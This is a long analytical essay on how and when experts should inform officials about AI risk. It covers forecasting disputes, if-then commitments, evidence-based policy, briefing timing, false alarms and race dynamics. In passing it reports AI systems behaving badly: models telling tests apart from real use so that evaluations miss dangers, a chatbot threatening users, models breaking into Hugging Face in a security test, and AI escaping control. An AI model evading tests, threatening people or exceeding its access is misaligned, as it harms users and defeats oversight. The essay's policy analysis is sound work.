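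Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to detect a forecaster who is perfect except that she never gives a probability below 1 per cent. They assume questions spread evenly over all probabilities, so few concern rare events, and a test using only rare events would need far fewer forecasts. If she gave a 1 per cent chance to each of 500 unrelated accidents, she would expect about five to happen, and if none did, her estimates were almost certainly too high. But nobody can collect 500 unrelated risks of human extinction, so their conclusion still holds for extinction, the case they care about.

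The estimates also vary widely. In a 2022 tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 still ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The median estimate among people with strong forecasting records was 0.38 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of a disputed belief it cannot justify to them. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development.

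### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

One reply is that officials already have to act on estimates of this kind. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) gives the example of nuclear escalation. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, but governments still have to judge whether a given step in Ukraine would make their use more likely.

Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, also argues that changes in a forecast are informative. Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34 per cent in mid-December 2021, 45 per cent in late January and 70 per cent on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. That is a good reason to consult forecasters about wars, but a much weaker one to consult them about extinction, because if extinction happened, no one would be alive to score the forecasts.

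Forecasts of AI's abilities are easier to check, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept those. In the spring, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted the longest software task the best AI could complete four times out of five by the end of 2026, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours, compared with the 1.5 hours the best AI could manage at the time. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model was measured at 3.1 hours. An official can reasonably conclude that this panel may be underestimating how fast AI is improving at software tasks.

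A decision to adopt or reject a measure implies an estimate of how much it would reduce the risk, even if nobody has made one. If a measure costs *C* and reduces the chance of a loss *L* by *d*, it is worth its cost when *d* × *L* is greater than *C*. Suppose an official rejects a £10 million measure against a £100 billion loss because nobody can estimate the risk. She is acting as though the measure would reduce the chance of the loss by less than one in 10,000, unless she has another objection, such as the freedom it would take away.

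A wide range of estimates can also be useful. A doctoral student, writing in the newsletter of the AI critic Gary Marcus, argues that P(doom), the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe, matters only for particular decisions. If a measure is worth adopting whenever it reduces the risk by more than one in 10,000, and every credible estimate of the reduction lies between one in 1,000 and one in 20, the experts' disagreement doesn't affect the decision.

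Narayanan and Kapoor rely on an estimate themselves when they say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, they can't be confident that restrictions would increase it. Their case is strong against using a single extinction percentage to justify an expensive law, but much weaker against ranges given with reasons or forecasts that can be checked within a few years.

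### Four ways to describe a threat to the power grid

The risk that AI helps an attacker disable a power grid is easier to estimate than the risk of extinction, because grids have failed before and engineers can safely test parts of an attack. An adviser could describe the danger in any of these ways (the details are invented).

| Form | What the official hears |
|---|---|
| Single probability | "There is a 10 per cent chance that attackers will use AI to black out a region by 2030." |
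| Range with sources | "Grid engineers say 1 to 3 per cent, because utilities can restore power by hand. AI security researchers say 10 to 40 per cent, because they doubt that utilities still have enough trained staff." |
| Conditional statement | "If an AI system can guide an unskilled attacker from a utility's office computers to its substation controls, its developer must restrict access and utilities must be able to run substations by hand." |
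| Observable signs | "Worry more if an AI completes a simulated attack in a government test, if police catch criminals using AI against a utility, or if a utility fails a drill in restoring power by hand." |

With the single probability, the official can compare the grid with other dangers, which is useful if one budget has to cover them all. But she can't work out from it what to do about the grid, and she may misjudge whether 10 per cent is large. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself an optimist about AI because her P(doom) was only 15 per cent.

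Single numbers are also easily repeated without their caveats. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton as saying "nobody knows how to estimate it" before calling a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". NDTV reported simply that Hinton says there is a 10 per cent chance. An aide who asked a chatbot for a second opinion might well get the same number. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 models, which probably learned their answers from the same public debate.

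Seeing the range can prompt the official to ask why the two groups differ. In this example they differ about staffing, which she can check by calling a utility. But she may instead take the midpoint, quote whichever end suits her, or decide that the experts know nothing. If she is prone to variance neglect, she may hardly notice how wide the range is. She could also mistake a margin of error for a range of opinion. Saeri and colleagues report a panel average of 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks, with a range of 15.1 to 27.5 per cent, but that range shows the uncertainty in the average, and individual experts may have been much further apart.

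To respond to the conditional statement, the official has to decide in advance what she would require and who would have to do it, but she doesn't need to know when the capability will arrive. She might mistake the statement for a prediction that the capability will arrive soon, or assume that the grid is safe until someone announces that the capability exists. The word "can" also needs a definition, because an AI that succeeds once in a hundred attempts is much less dangerous than one that succeeds every time.

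The list of signs gives the official a reason to keep watching, perhaps by asking for a report every six months. Hickman thinks identifying such precursors is a large part of what forecasting offers policymakers. But the official may treat the list as complete and take a quiet year as proof of safety, when a careful attacker might show none of the signs beforehand. She could also overreact to a single sign, such as a failed drill, which is evidence of a weakness in the grid but not of anything about AI.

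Signs can also reveal mistakes in an expert's estimate. Hickman imagines someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled attack that shuts down the US grid for a day at 1 per cent. If the attack happened, this person would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because the attack scenario alone contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the person's total.

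If there is time to tell an official only one thing, the conditional statement is probably best, because the official can act on it without deciding which forecaster to believe. The signs can then help define its trigger.

### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop conditional rules for AI in 2023, explains them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under an if-then commitment, a developer whose AI model has capability X must have protections Y in place or delay the model. Companies can adopt such commitments voluntarily, and regulators could enforce them.

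Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The trigger is an AI whose guidance would give a determined person a substantial chance, such as more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person would have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The developer could then release the model only in a form that reliably kept such a person from getting this help, and would have to store it where terrorists were highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that couldn't do both should not release or even keep the model. In a follow-up, Karnofsky (2024) considers which other capabilities should trigger action.

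People can accept this arrangement even if they disagree widely about when the capability will arrive. Those who expect it next year expect the protections then too, and those who think it will never arrive expect to pay for little more than tests.

The tests are the weak point, because nobody can ethically test whether a model helps someone carry out a real biological attack. Testers might ask volunteers to do similar laboratory work with a harmless microbe, but more often they just ask the model questions about biology. Answering these questions is easier than guiding an attack, so a model that answers them badly is probably a poor adviser. If it answers them well, the developer can add protections before the model becomes dangerous. But a model may also do badly because the testers prompted it poorly, and it may become more capable later when someone gives it better tools. Karnofsky concedes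 that testers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely.

The more often a test misses dangerous models, the less a pass should reassure an official. Suppose ten of every 100 models have the dangerous capability, and the test never raises a false alarm. If it misses one dangerous model in five, 92 models pass, of which two (2.2 per cent) are dangerous. If it misses three in five, 96 pass, of which six (6.3 per cent) are dangerous, not much better than the 10 per cent before testing. An official should ask for the miss rate, though testers may not know it, because measuring it requires models they already know to be dangerous.

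Even a test that works may not lead to action. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes a hypothetical commitment from 2020 to pause development if AI showed deceptive or misaligned behaviour, and argues that companies should now pause because AI models have done this or come close. It is easy to choose a trigger after seeing what happened. Still, people may get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them, which is a good reason to write down the trigger in advance and name the person who must act on it.

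Karnofsky does not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large profits, and thinks regulation will eventually have to replace those commitments. Regulators would have to decide which activities the rules cover. His example limits how companies release and store a model, but such rules might not have prevented OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face during a security test. Regulators would also need to set conditions for the tests.

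## The argument for informing officials early, premise by premise

A regulator can only set a trigger for a danger that someone in government has already heard of. People who brief officials before experts agree usually rely on an argument with five premises, though few of them write it out:

- Premise 1: The danger may arrive before experts agree about it.
- Premise 2: Institutions need years to prepare.
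- Premise 3: Officials are more open before the parties take sides.
- Premise 4: If independent experts stay silent, interested parties will do the teaching.
- Premise 5: Informed officials choose better.
- Conclusion: Independent experts should inform officials before experts agree.

The argument depends on premise 5, because informing officials early is pointless if it doesn't improve their decisions. Premises 1 and 2 give a reason for urgency only if both are true, since a government that could prepare in a month could wait for the experts. Premises 3 and 4 strengthen the argument, but it could hold without them.

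### The danger may arrive before experts agree

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes what scholars now call the Collingridge dilemma, that a technology is easiest to steer when people understand it least. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes him: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

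Biologists in 1974 were in the first position, because they could pause their experiments but could not say whether the experiments were dangerous. Climate scientists in 1979 were closer to the second, since the economy already ran on coal and oil. In response to this dilemma, Collingridge wanted governments to act early in ways they could revise as evidence came in.

Bengio, who chairs an international panel of AI experts, and his co-authors describe a related problem, the "evidence dilemma", in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. Collingridge worried about a technology becoming established while officials hesitate, but AI may also change while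 researchers are still measuring it. An earlier edition of the report, quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), warned that a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to reduce the risk.

The 2026 edition adds a reason to doubt that experts will agree in time. AI models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a test may miss a dangerous capability. If that continues, evidence from tests could become less reliable as models become more powerful.

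*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) similarly argues that early action, even on poor information, might prevent harms that spread through connected systems, such as those caused by a flaw in a stock-trading tool that many firms use. By the time good information is available, action might no longer work.

The philosopher Toby Ord also thinks officials can't wait for an answer. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), he forecasts when we will have AI that doubles the pace of scientific progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His median is 2038, but his 80 per cent range runs from 3 to 100 years away. He expects the uncertainty to last until shortly before such AI arrives. He worries that ministers who hear this will pick the date that suits them, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and acts as if it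 won't.

The word "may" makes premise 1 too weak to help an official choose which warnings deserve her time, because almost any imagined danger may arrive before experts agree about it, including the many that never arrive. The premise gives her a reason to listen, but it doesn't settle how much evidence she should want before she acts.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In September 2024, seventeen academics proposed an answer to that question in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the evidence for the risk should meet a high standard. Otherwise a major law might do more harm than good.

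California was then debating SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Transformer noted that many people calling for evidence-based policy opposed the bill and doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe. When they used the phrase, it implied that governments should not act on such risks until more evidence appeared. Governor Gavin Newsom used similar language when he vetoed the bill.

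Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the existing evidence is biased, so a government that relies on it will overlook some risks. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also hard to measure, and unprecedented ones leave no evidence beforehand. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth, and those successes had helped engineers discount the warnings.

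They also note that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries delayed regulation for years by asking for more evidence. To show that arguments about AI can sound similar, they print a 1965 statement to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 passage against climate action and a 2024 letter about SB 1047, and invite readers to guess which is which. The resemblance proves little, because someone who honestly thought the evidence was thin would write much the same sentences.

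Their better argument rests on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their AI systems, while process regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a rule requiring nutrition labels is process. Ignorance about a risk can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce a reporting rule, because the reports would reduce the ignorance. Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and incident reporting. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them and Britain had adopted one.

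The two papers are closer than their titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues set their high standard only for highly committal policy. They also wanted more transparency from developers, an early-warning system, and a blueprint, similar to a set of if-then commitments, that matches possible conditions to policy responses. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can justify delaying substantive rules. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether governments should compel companies to produce evidence now. Casper and colleagues have the stronger case on this point, because the companies hold much of the evidence and have little reason to volunteer the damaging parts. Governments have since moved some way towards their position. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the European Union and the United States have called for, and begun to introduce, measures that would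 produce evidence faster.

A briefing commits an official to even less than a reporting rule does, so the standard that Bommasani and colleagues propose wouldn't rule out briefings. But briefings often lead to requests. ControlAI's briefings led to a bill that would ban a whole class of AI systems, which is among the most committal kinds of policy. An expert can brief a legislator on superintelligence today and, without contradiction, want much better evidence before supporting the ban.

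### Institutions need years to prepare

Some preparations are slow whatever the danger. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* considers what would happen if AI quickly put many people out of work. Better unemployment insurance, retraining and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs would each take years to pass into law and set up, so a government that waited for the job losses would not have them ready in time.

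In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord calls one cause of such delays "serial depth": some work consists of stages that people must finish in order. A government that wants to license AI developers might have to hire people who understand the models, then devise tests, write rules based on the tests, and set up a regulator. If each stage takes a year, the job takes four years, and quadrupling the budget won't reduce that to one.

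Governments can move faster than this in an emergency, as the United States did with smallpox vaccine in 2001. But that kind of vaccine had existed for centuries, and nobody could order a working method for controlling a superintelligence at such short notice.

A more serious objection is that officials may prepare for the wrong thing. Ord's essay also describes "nearsightedness", meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what it will look like or what would help. He thinks specific research done decades ahead could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, because it may address the wrong risk or become much easier with later tools. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) mentions early attempts to regulate cyberspace as examples of rules that reached too far.

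The European Union's AI Act seems to support both the premise and the objection. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) asked experts about the future of European AI policy, and most expected AI to outpace governments over the next decade. One expert observed that the Act took years to draft, yet many people still thought it was rushed and too early. A law may take years to write and still be passed before anyone knows what it should cover.

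It makes sense to start with measures that would be useful under most forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends continuous investment in research and skilled people regardless of when anyone expects AGI. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends "adaptive governance", in which institutions act on the best evidence they have, state what they don't know, and revise their controls as they learn more. That requires staff who can tell when a control has stopped working. Preparations also need upkeep, as the mask shortages of 2020 showed.

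### Officials are more open before the parties take sides

Some direct evidence supports premise 3, though it comes from an earlier period and concerns milder subjects. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), combined a survey of American state legislators with studies of AI laws passed between 2019 and 2022. They emailed 7,355 legislators starting in December 2021, and 129 from 44 states replied.

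Sixty-five per cent of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Seventy per cent of Republicans and 76 per cent of Democrats considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. Fewer than 2 per cent of those invited took part, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. The survey took place almost a year before ChatGPT was released, when AI policy mostly dealt with issues such as hiring software and facial recognition.

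The laws show how that agreement held up in practice.

| Law | Main requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho 2019, software that assesses defendants before trial | Open the software's records to the public | Unanimous |
| Illinois 2019, AI in job interviews | Tell applicants and get their consent | Support from both parties |
| Illinois 2021, amendment to the 2019 law | Report applicants' race if AI alone decides who gets an in-person interview | Some Republicans opposed |
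| Colorado 2021, insurance pricing | Insurers test their own systems and report the results | Party line |
| Colorado 2022, facial recognition | Pause purchases by police and schools | Some Republicans in favour |

The Idaho bill at first required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents denied that there was a racial problem, and one called the bill a solution in search of a problem. The Republican sponsor then dropped the bias requirement and argued only that the public should be able to see how the software worked, which legislators could agree on even if they disagreed about race.

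The two Colorado bills differed in who gave evidence. In 2021, ten insurance associations spoke against the pricing bill or asked for radical changes, twelve civil-rights and consumer groups spoke for it, and no academics appeared. A year later, six academics supported the facial-recognition bill, and only two witnesses opposed it. This fits the survey, in which legislators from both parties ranked academics second among the people to consult on AI's ethical implications. But the bills covered different subjects, so the academics' testimony may not explain how legislators voted.

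Jacobson and colleagues give several reasons why the room for bipartisan agreement narrowed. Legislators began to connect AI to issues such as racial justice, on which the parties already had positions. AI companies became better at lobbying. And as proposals moved from telling people about AI to regulating it more strictly, they exposed an older disagreement about government. In the survey, 67 per cent of Democrats but only 38 per cent of Republicans preferred formal regulation to a looser approach.

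This suggests an objection to premise 3. The early agreement may have lasted only because nobody had said exactly what they wanted. Jacobson and colleagues call it a possible "pseudo-consensus". Some Democrats may have accepted weak rules as a first step, while some Republicans may have accepted them to avoid stronger ones. An expert who briefs officials during such a period may mistake their vagueness for open-mindedness. Still, Idaho passed its law, and a modest law that both parties support may be worth having even if the agreement goes no further. The researchers examined only bills that passed, so it is unknown how often partisanship kills such bills.

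The Illinois amendment also bears on the dispute about evidence. It was a process rule with no enforcement, but it still started a partisan argument about burdens on small businesses. This suggests that the downside of registration rules may be larger than the "practically negligible" one Casper and colleagues describe.

### Whether education speeds the taking of sides

A good briefing makes a danger more specific by covering what could go wrong, who might be responsible and what a law could do. Those details divided the parties in Illinois and Colorado, so educating officials could help to end the period of openness it is meant to use.

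Zelizer found that information influenced legislators most on bills they already leaned towards, which suggests another way this could happen. If Democrats lean towards regulating AI and Republicans don't, the same briefing could widen the gap between them even if nothing in it is partisan.

The average change in support does not show whether the gap between the parties has grown. If a briefing raises support for a safety bill by 10 percentage points in both parties, the gap stays the same. If it raises support by 20 points among Democrats and not at all among Republicans, the average gain in an evenly divided legislature is still 10 points, but the gap grows by 20. An organisation that counts only its total supporters would report the same success in both cases.

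No one appears to have measured how AI briefings affect the party gap. The best recent sign is that senators from both parties were negotiating the safety bill in September 2026, after more than three years of briefings by many groups. The briefings have evidently not made cooperation impossible. The period of openness has also lasted longer than premise 3 might suggest, at least for catastrophic risks. A briefer can lower the risk of widening the gap by choosing messengers whom both parties trust and by reaching members of both at about the same time.

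### If independent experts stay silent, interested parties will do the teaching

Companies already meet British ministers far more often than everyone else does, and they also influence the research that officials might use to check their claims. Casper and colleagues note that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. They also cite a study in which a large majority of computer-science professors had worked for a big technology company or accepted its money.

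Public debate is unlikely to fill the gap. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared about five million public tweets on AI with messages from members of Congress between 2017 and 2020. Public discussion drew Congress's attention to AI only when it was about the economy, and discussion of ethics had no detectable influence.

But interested parties sometimes teach officials something useful. The American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail, was a leading supporter of the Idaho law. The software threatened those companies' business by letting courts release more people without bail. The coalition's director, who helped draft the bill, made a fair point when he told legislators that they couldn't see inside the software.

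Independence is also harder to find than the premise implies. If most computer scientists have received industry money, an official who wants an independent one will have few to choose from. Casper and colleagues complain that five of the seventeen authors who called for evidence-based policy had undisclosed ties to AI or technology companies. A later note on the article states that some authors had other affiliations, without naming them. Campaigners have interests too, since their funding depends on people taking the danger seriously.

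A weaker version of the premise is easier to defend, namely that an official who hears from only one interest will find it hard to notice what that interest leaves out. Officials are more likely to be in that position when independent experts stay silent. But how much another expert adds depends on who is already talking to them. In 2023 many congressional offices had heard little about catastrophic AI risk from anyone. By the autumn of 2026, the heads of the AI companies, campaigners, resigning employees and Nobel Prize winners were offering their views, so an office would probably have gained less from another warning than from someone who could help it compare what it had already heard.

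### Informed officials choose better

In theory, free and accurate information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average, because she can ignore it. These conditions don't hold for officials, because the information may be wrong, it takes time they could spend on other problems, and the experiments suggest they give new results too much weight.

The Brazilian mayors provide the best evidence for the premise, because trials had already shown that the reminder letters worked. The evidence from legislators is weaker, since cosponsoring a bill or citing research doesn't show that the law was better.

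Partial information can mislead even careful people. Learning more about fission made the threat of a German atomic bomb look more serious, and the physics alone could not correct that impression. An official who learns how a superintelligence might escape control, but not whether a proposed treaty could prevent that, may be in a similar position.

It may also take decades to find out whether an official chose well about a disputed catastrophe, if anyone ever does. Until researchers at least test officials' capacity after a briefing, premise 5 is plausible for officials who learn to judge proposals but doubtful for those who only learn to worry.

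### When to brief

Even if all five premises are true, "early" could mean this year or three years from now. The following figures are invented to illustrate the choice.

Suppose officials will need to act on a danger in year 2, year 5 or year 15, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A briefing becomes useful after two years, because people need time to think and draft proposals. Each year, a fifth of those still informed leave their jobs or forget. The share still informed *t* years after the briefing is therefore 0.8 to the power *t*, where *t* is at least 2.

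| | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 15 | Expected share informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief now | 64% | 33% | 4% | 24% |
| Brief in year 3 | 0% | 64% | 7% | 23% |
| Brief both times | 64% | 64% | 7% | 35% |

The last column averages the figures for each year, weighted by that year's probability. For a briefing now, the average is 0.2 × 64 + 0.3 × 33 + 0.5 × 4, or about 24 per cent. The bottom row assumes that the second briefing replaces the first, so hearing the message twice adds no benefit.

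If there is money for only one briefing, its date hardly matters. Giving both is clearly better, unless the one in year 0 makes officials less likely to listen in year 3, as it might if nothing has happened by then. The later briefing adds 22.6 percentage points by itself, and the early one adds another 12.8, all from the chance that officials must act in year 2. Adding the early briefing is therefore worthwhile unless it reduces the later one's effect by more than about 57 per cent (12.8 ÷ 22.6).

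That threshold depends heavily on the forecast. If the chance of needing to act in year 2 is only 0.05, and the difference is added to the chance for year 15, the early briefing is worthwhile only if it reduces the later one's effect by less than about 14 per cent. People who disagree about timelines can therefore reasonably disagree about briefing officials now, even if they agree about everything else.

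The assumed loss of a fifth a year is probably too low. Jacobson and colleagues report that American state legislators had served 6.1 years on average. If they leave at a steady rate, about one in six goes each year (1 ÷ 6.1, or 16 per cent), so the example assumes that only about one in twenty of those who stay forgets each year. Aides may well leave sooner than the legislators they work for. If the loss is a third a year, the expected shares fall to 13 per cent for a briefing now, 14 per cent for one in year 3 and 23 per cent for both. The early briefing is then worthwhile unless it removes more than about 65 per cent of the later one's effect.

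The table's lowest figures are for year 15, which has half the probability. With two briefings, only 7 per cent of officials would be informed by then. Repeating the briefing every three years would raise the overall expected share from 35 to 58 per cent, a bigger gain than any choice of starting date could give.

Even people with short timelines should plan for different officials to be in office when transformative AI arrives. Kokotajlo is one of the best-known forecasters of rapid progress, yet his forecast implies that the current administration will probably be gone by then. Ord divides that forecast by presidential term and finds a 28 per cent chance of arrival in the current term, 35 per cent in the next and 37 per cent later.

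### Alarm and general judgement

Ord's 2014 essay suggests what to teach policymakers as well as when. Nearsightedness about future risks is a reason to leave specific work until later, but it matters less for work that changes the direction of later efforts, improves people's skills or brings in more people. Skills, money and political influence can be used on whichever problem turns out to matter. Ord therefore recommended putting more effort into general work over the following decade and more into research on specific risks after that.

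That decade has passed, and he now expects much less time than the 25 to 35 years he had in mind in 2014. But he still thinks people undervalue slow projects. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps roughly 80 per cent of its value. By the same reasoning, a five-year programme to train legislative staff would probably finish in time.

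The five premises don't distinguish between alarming officials about one outcome and improving their general judgement. Suppose a measure costs £1 billion and would prevent a £5 billion loss if the danger is real. An uninformed official does nothing, and an alarmed official always adopts the measure. A trained official adopts it for 80 per cent of real dangers and 20 per cent of false ones. The table shows the average cost in each case, again with invented figures.

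| Chance that the danger is real | Uninformed | Alarmed | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £0.5bn | £1bn | £0.36bn |
| 30% | £1.5bn | £1bn | £0.68bn |
| 60% | £3bn | £1bn | £1.16bn |

When the chance is 10 per cent, alarm makes the official's decisions worse than leaving her alone, while training improves them. Alarm does better than training only once the chance passes 50 per cent. Campaigners can fairly reply that a catastrophe would cost far more than five times as much as preventing it. If the loss were £50 billion, always acting would be cheaper than training once the chance passed about 8 per cent. Alarm about extinction can therefore make sense even if it is probably mistaken, provided that the measure works and doesn't cost too much, but an official still needs judgement to assess both conditions.

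The value of judgement depends less on timelines being right. An official who has learned to ask how often a test misses dangerous models can ask any company that in any year, whereas a warning that AI will become dangerous in 2027 is of little use in 2030 if it hasn't. But training takes longer, so if the danger is two years away, a frightened minister with a sound bill in front of her may do more good than a course for her staff that ends in five years.

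It may also win less political support. In the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, Republicans were about as likely as Democrats to want regulation to start immediately, but about 31 percentage points less likely to support building the government's own capacity and expertise in AI. Some of them may have objected to a larger government, in which case training existing staff would be easier to defend than creating a new agency.

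Busy officials are also unlikely to sit through a course on judging technologies in general. Ord similarly concedes that a movement in his own field will struggle to hold people's interest if it never works on a concrete problem. Someone briefing officials could start with one danger and spend most of the meeting on a real bill about it, asking what the bill would prevent, who would check, and what evidence would show that it had failed.

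## How early education can do harm

A briefer can follow all of this advice and still leave an official worse off. The official may stop trusting experts when a forecast fails, or decide that her country should build the dangerous technology before a rival does. She might help pass a law that fits AI as it was three years earlier, or lose interest in people AI is already harming.

### Warnings that miss their date

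After a false alarm, people may take the next alarm less seriously, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Tornado warnings are useful for studying it because about three in four warnings in the United States are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that otherwise similar tornadoes killed more people in areas with more false alarms. Expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. The study did not observe whether the victims had ignored a warning. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor and colleagues, 2015) asked people what they had done and found less protective action in counties with more false alarms.

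Other studies find little or no effect. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that the false-alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether they would take shelter. People who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) studied coastal South Carolina after two hurricanes in 1996 prompted evacuation orders but came ashore further north. It concluded that the false alarms had little influence on residents' decisions.

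False alarms probably do weaken later warnings in some places, but only modestly. The early briefing in the earlier example was worth giving unless it reduced the later one's effect by more than about 57 per cent, and the tornado research gives no sign of a loss that large. But people in Alabama already know that tornadoes exist, whereas an official who has heard a single warning about superintelligence may well doubt the whole idea, and companies that dislike regulation can remind her of every predicted date that has passed.

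The best-known false alarm in AI is probably GPT-2, a language model that wrote fairly fluent paragraphs. OpenAI described it in February 2019 but released only a small version. The company said people might use the full model to produce misleading news or spam, and called the decision an experiment. Journalists wrote headlines about an AI too dangerous to release, and many researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. That August, two recent graduates published their own copy, made with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

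Officials do not seem to have held this against the people involved. Jack Clark, who ran policy at OpenAI and defended the GPT-2 decision in public, testified to Congress in June 2025 as a co-founder of Anthropic, and one member told him "you are an expert and I am not". When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model in 2026, governments took the danger seriously. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Mythos highlighted the threat of AI-assisted hacking at about the time the US and China agreed to start talks on AI. Perhaps officials had forgiven the GPT-2 decision, though many had probably never heard of it.

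The House Select Committee on China's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025) also records three timelines that Clark gave Congress. In his opening statement, he said AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center" *could* be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027. He later told a questioner that Anthropic *expected* "truly transformative technology" by the end of 2026. A few minutes after that, he said very powerful systems were coming in "single-digit years". A member who wrote down only the second statement will soon be able to accuse him of a false alarm, and he will be able to cite the third in reply.

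Forecasts have moved both ways since then. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and by that November he was giving a date around 2030. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, suggested renaming *AI 2027*. In 2026 Kokotajlo's group moved its forecasts earlier again, and its November update predicted an intelligence explosion in 2027. An official who dismissed the group in 2025 because its date had moved later would have mistaken an ordinary revision for a refutation.

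The more likely a researcher says a danger is, the more trust he should lose if it does not appear by the date he gave. Suppose an official thinks a researcher is equally likely to be a sound judge or an alarmist. He gives a 30 per cent chance of a dangerous system by 2028, and she thinks the true chance is 30 per cent if he is sound and 5 per cent if he is an alarmist. If no such system appears by then, her confidence that he is sound should fall from 50 per cent to 42 per cent (0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.95)). If he had said 95 per cent, and she thought the true chance was 95 per cent if he is sound and still 5 per cent if he is an alarmist, it should fall to 5 per cent (0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95)).

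Experimental evidence supports giving the probability. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had volunteers decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Slightly reducing false alarms made little difference, but volunteers who also saw the chance of freezing made better decisions.

### Wanting the dangerous technology first

An official who learns that an AI system could shut down any power grid learns both that it would be a disaster if a rival had it and that it would be an advantage if her own country did. This makes it hard to convince her that AI is dangerous without also convincing her that it could be decisive.

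A further claim separates the two: whoever builds the system may be unable to control it. A builder who loses control gains nothing by being first. But experts dispute this claim more than they dispute AI's power, and it is harder to demonstrate in a meeting than a successful hack.

Even an official who believes a warning about losing control of superintelligence may want to race to build it. In an invented example, the outcomes score +10 if her country builds it first and controls it, −10 if a rival does, −100 if whoever builds it loses control, and 0 if nobody builds it. In this example, a rival will build it if her country alone holds back.

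| Chance that the builder keeps control | Race and win | Hold back alone | Both hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | +8.9 | −10.9 | 0 |
| 90% | −1 | −19 | 0 |
| 50% | −45 | −55 | 0 |

In every row, a country does better by racing than by holding back while its rival races, because the rival is just as likely to lose control. Greater danger makes an agreement more attractive, but it never makes holding back alone the better choice. A briefing that frightens the official without mentioning an agreement may therefore make her more eager to race.

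Racing can become the worse option if haste causes accidents. If a rival working alone would have a 90 per cent chance of keeping control, racing is worse once it lowers the chance for the official's own country below about 74 per cent. The official therefore needs to know how much racing adds to the danger, as well as how large the danger is.

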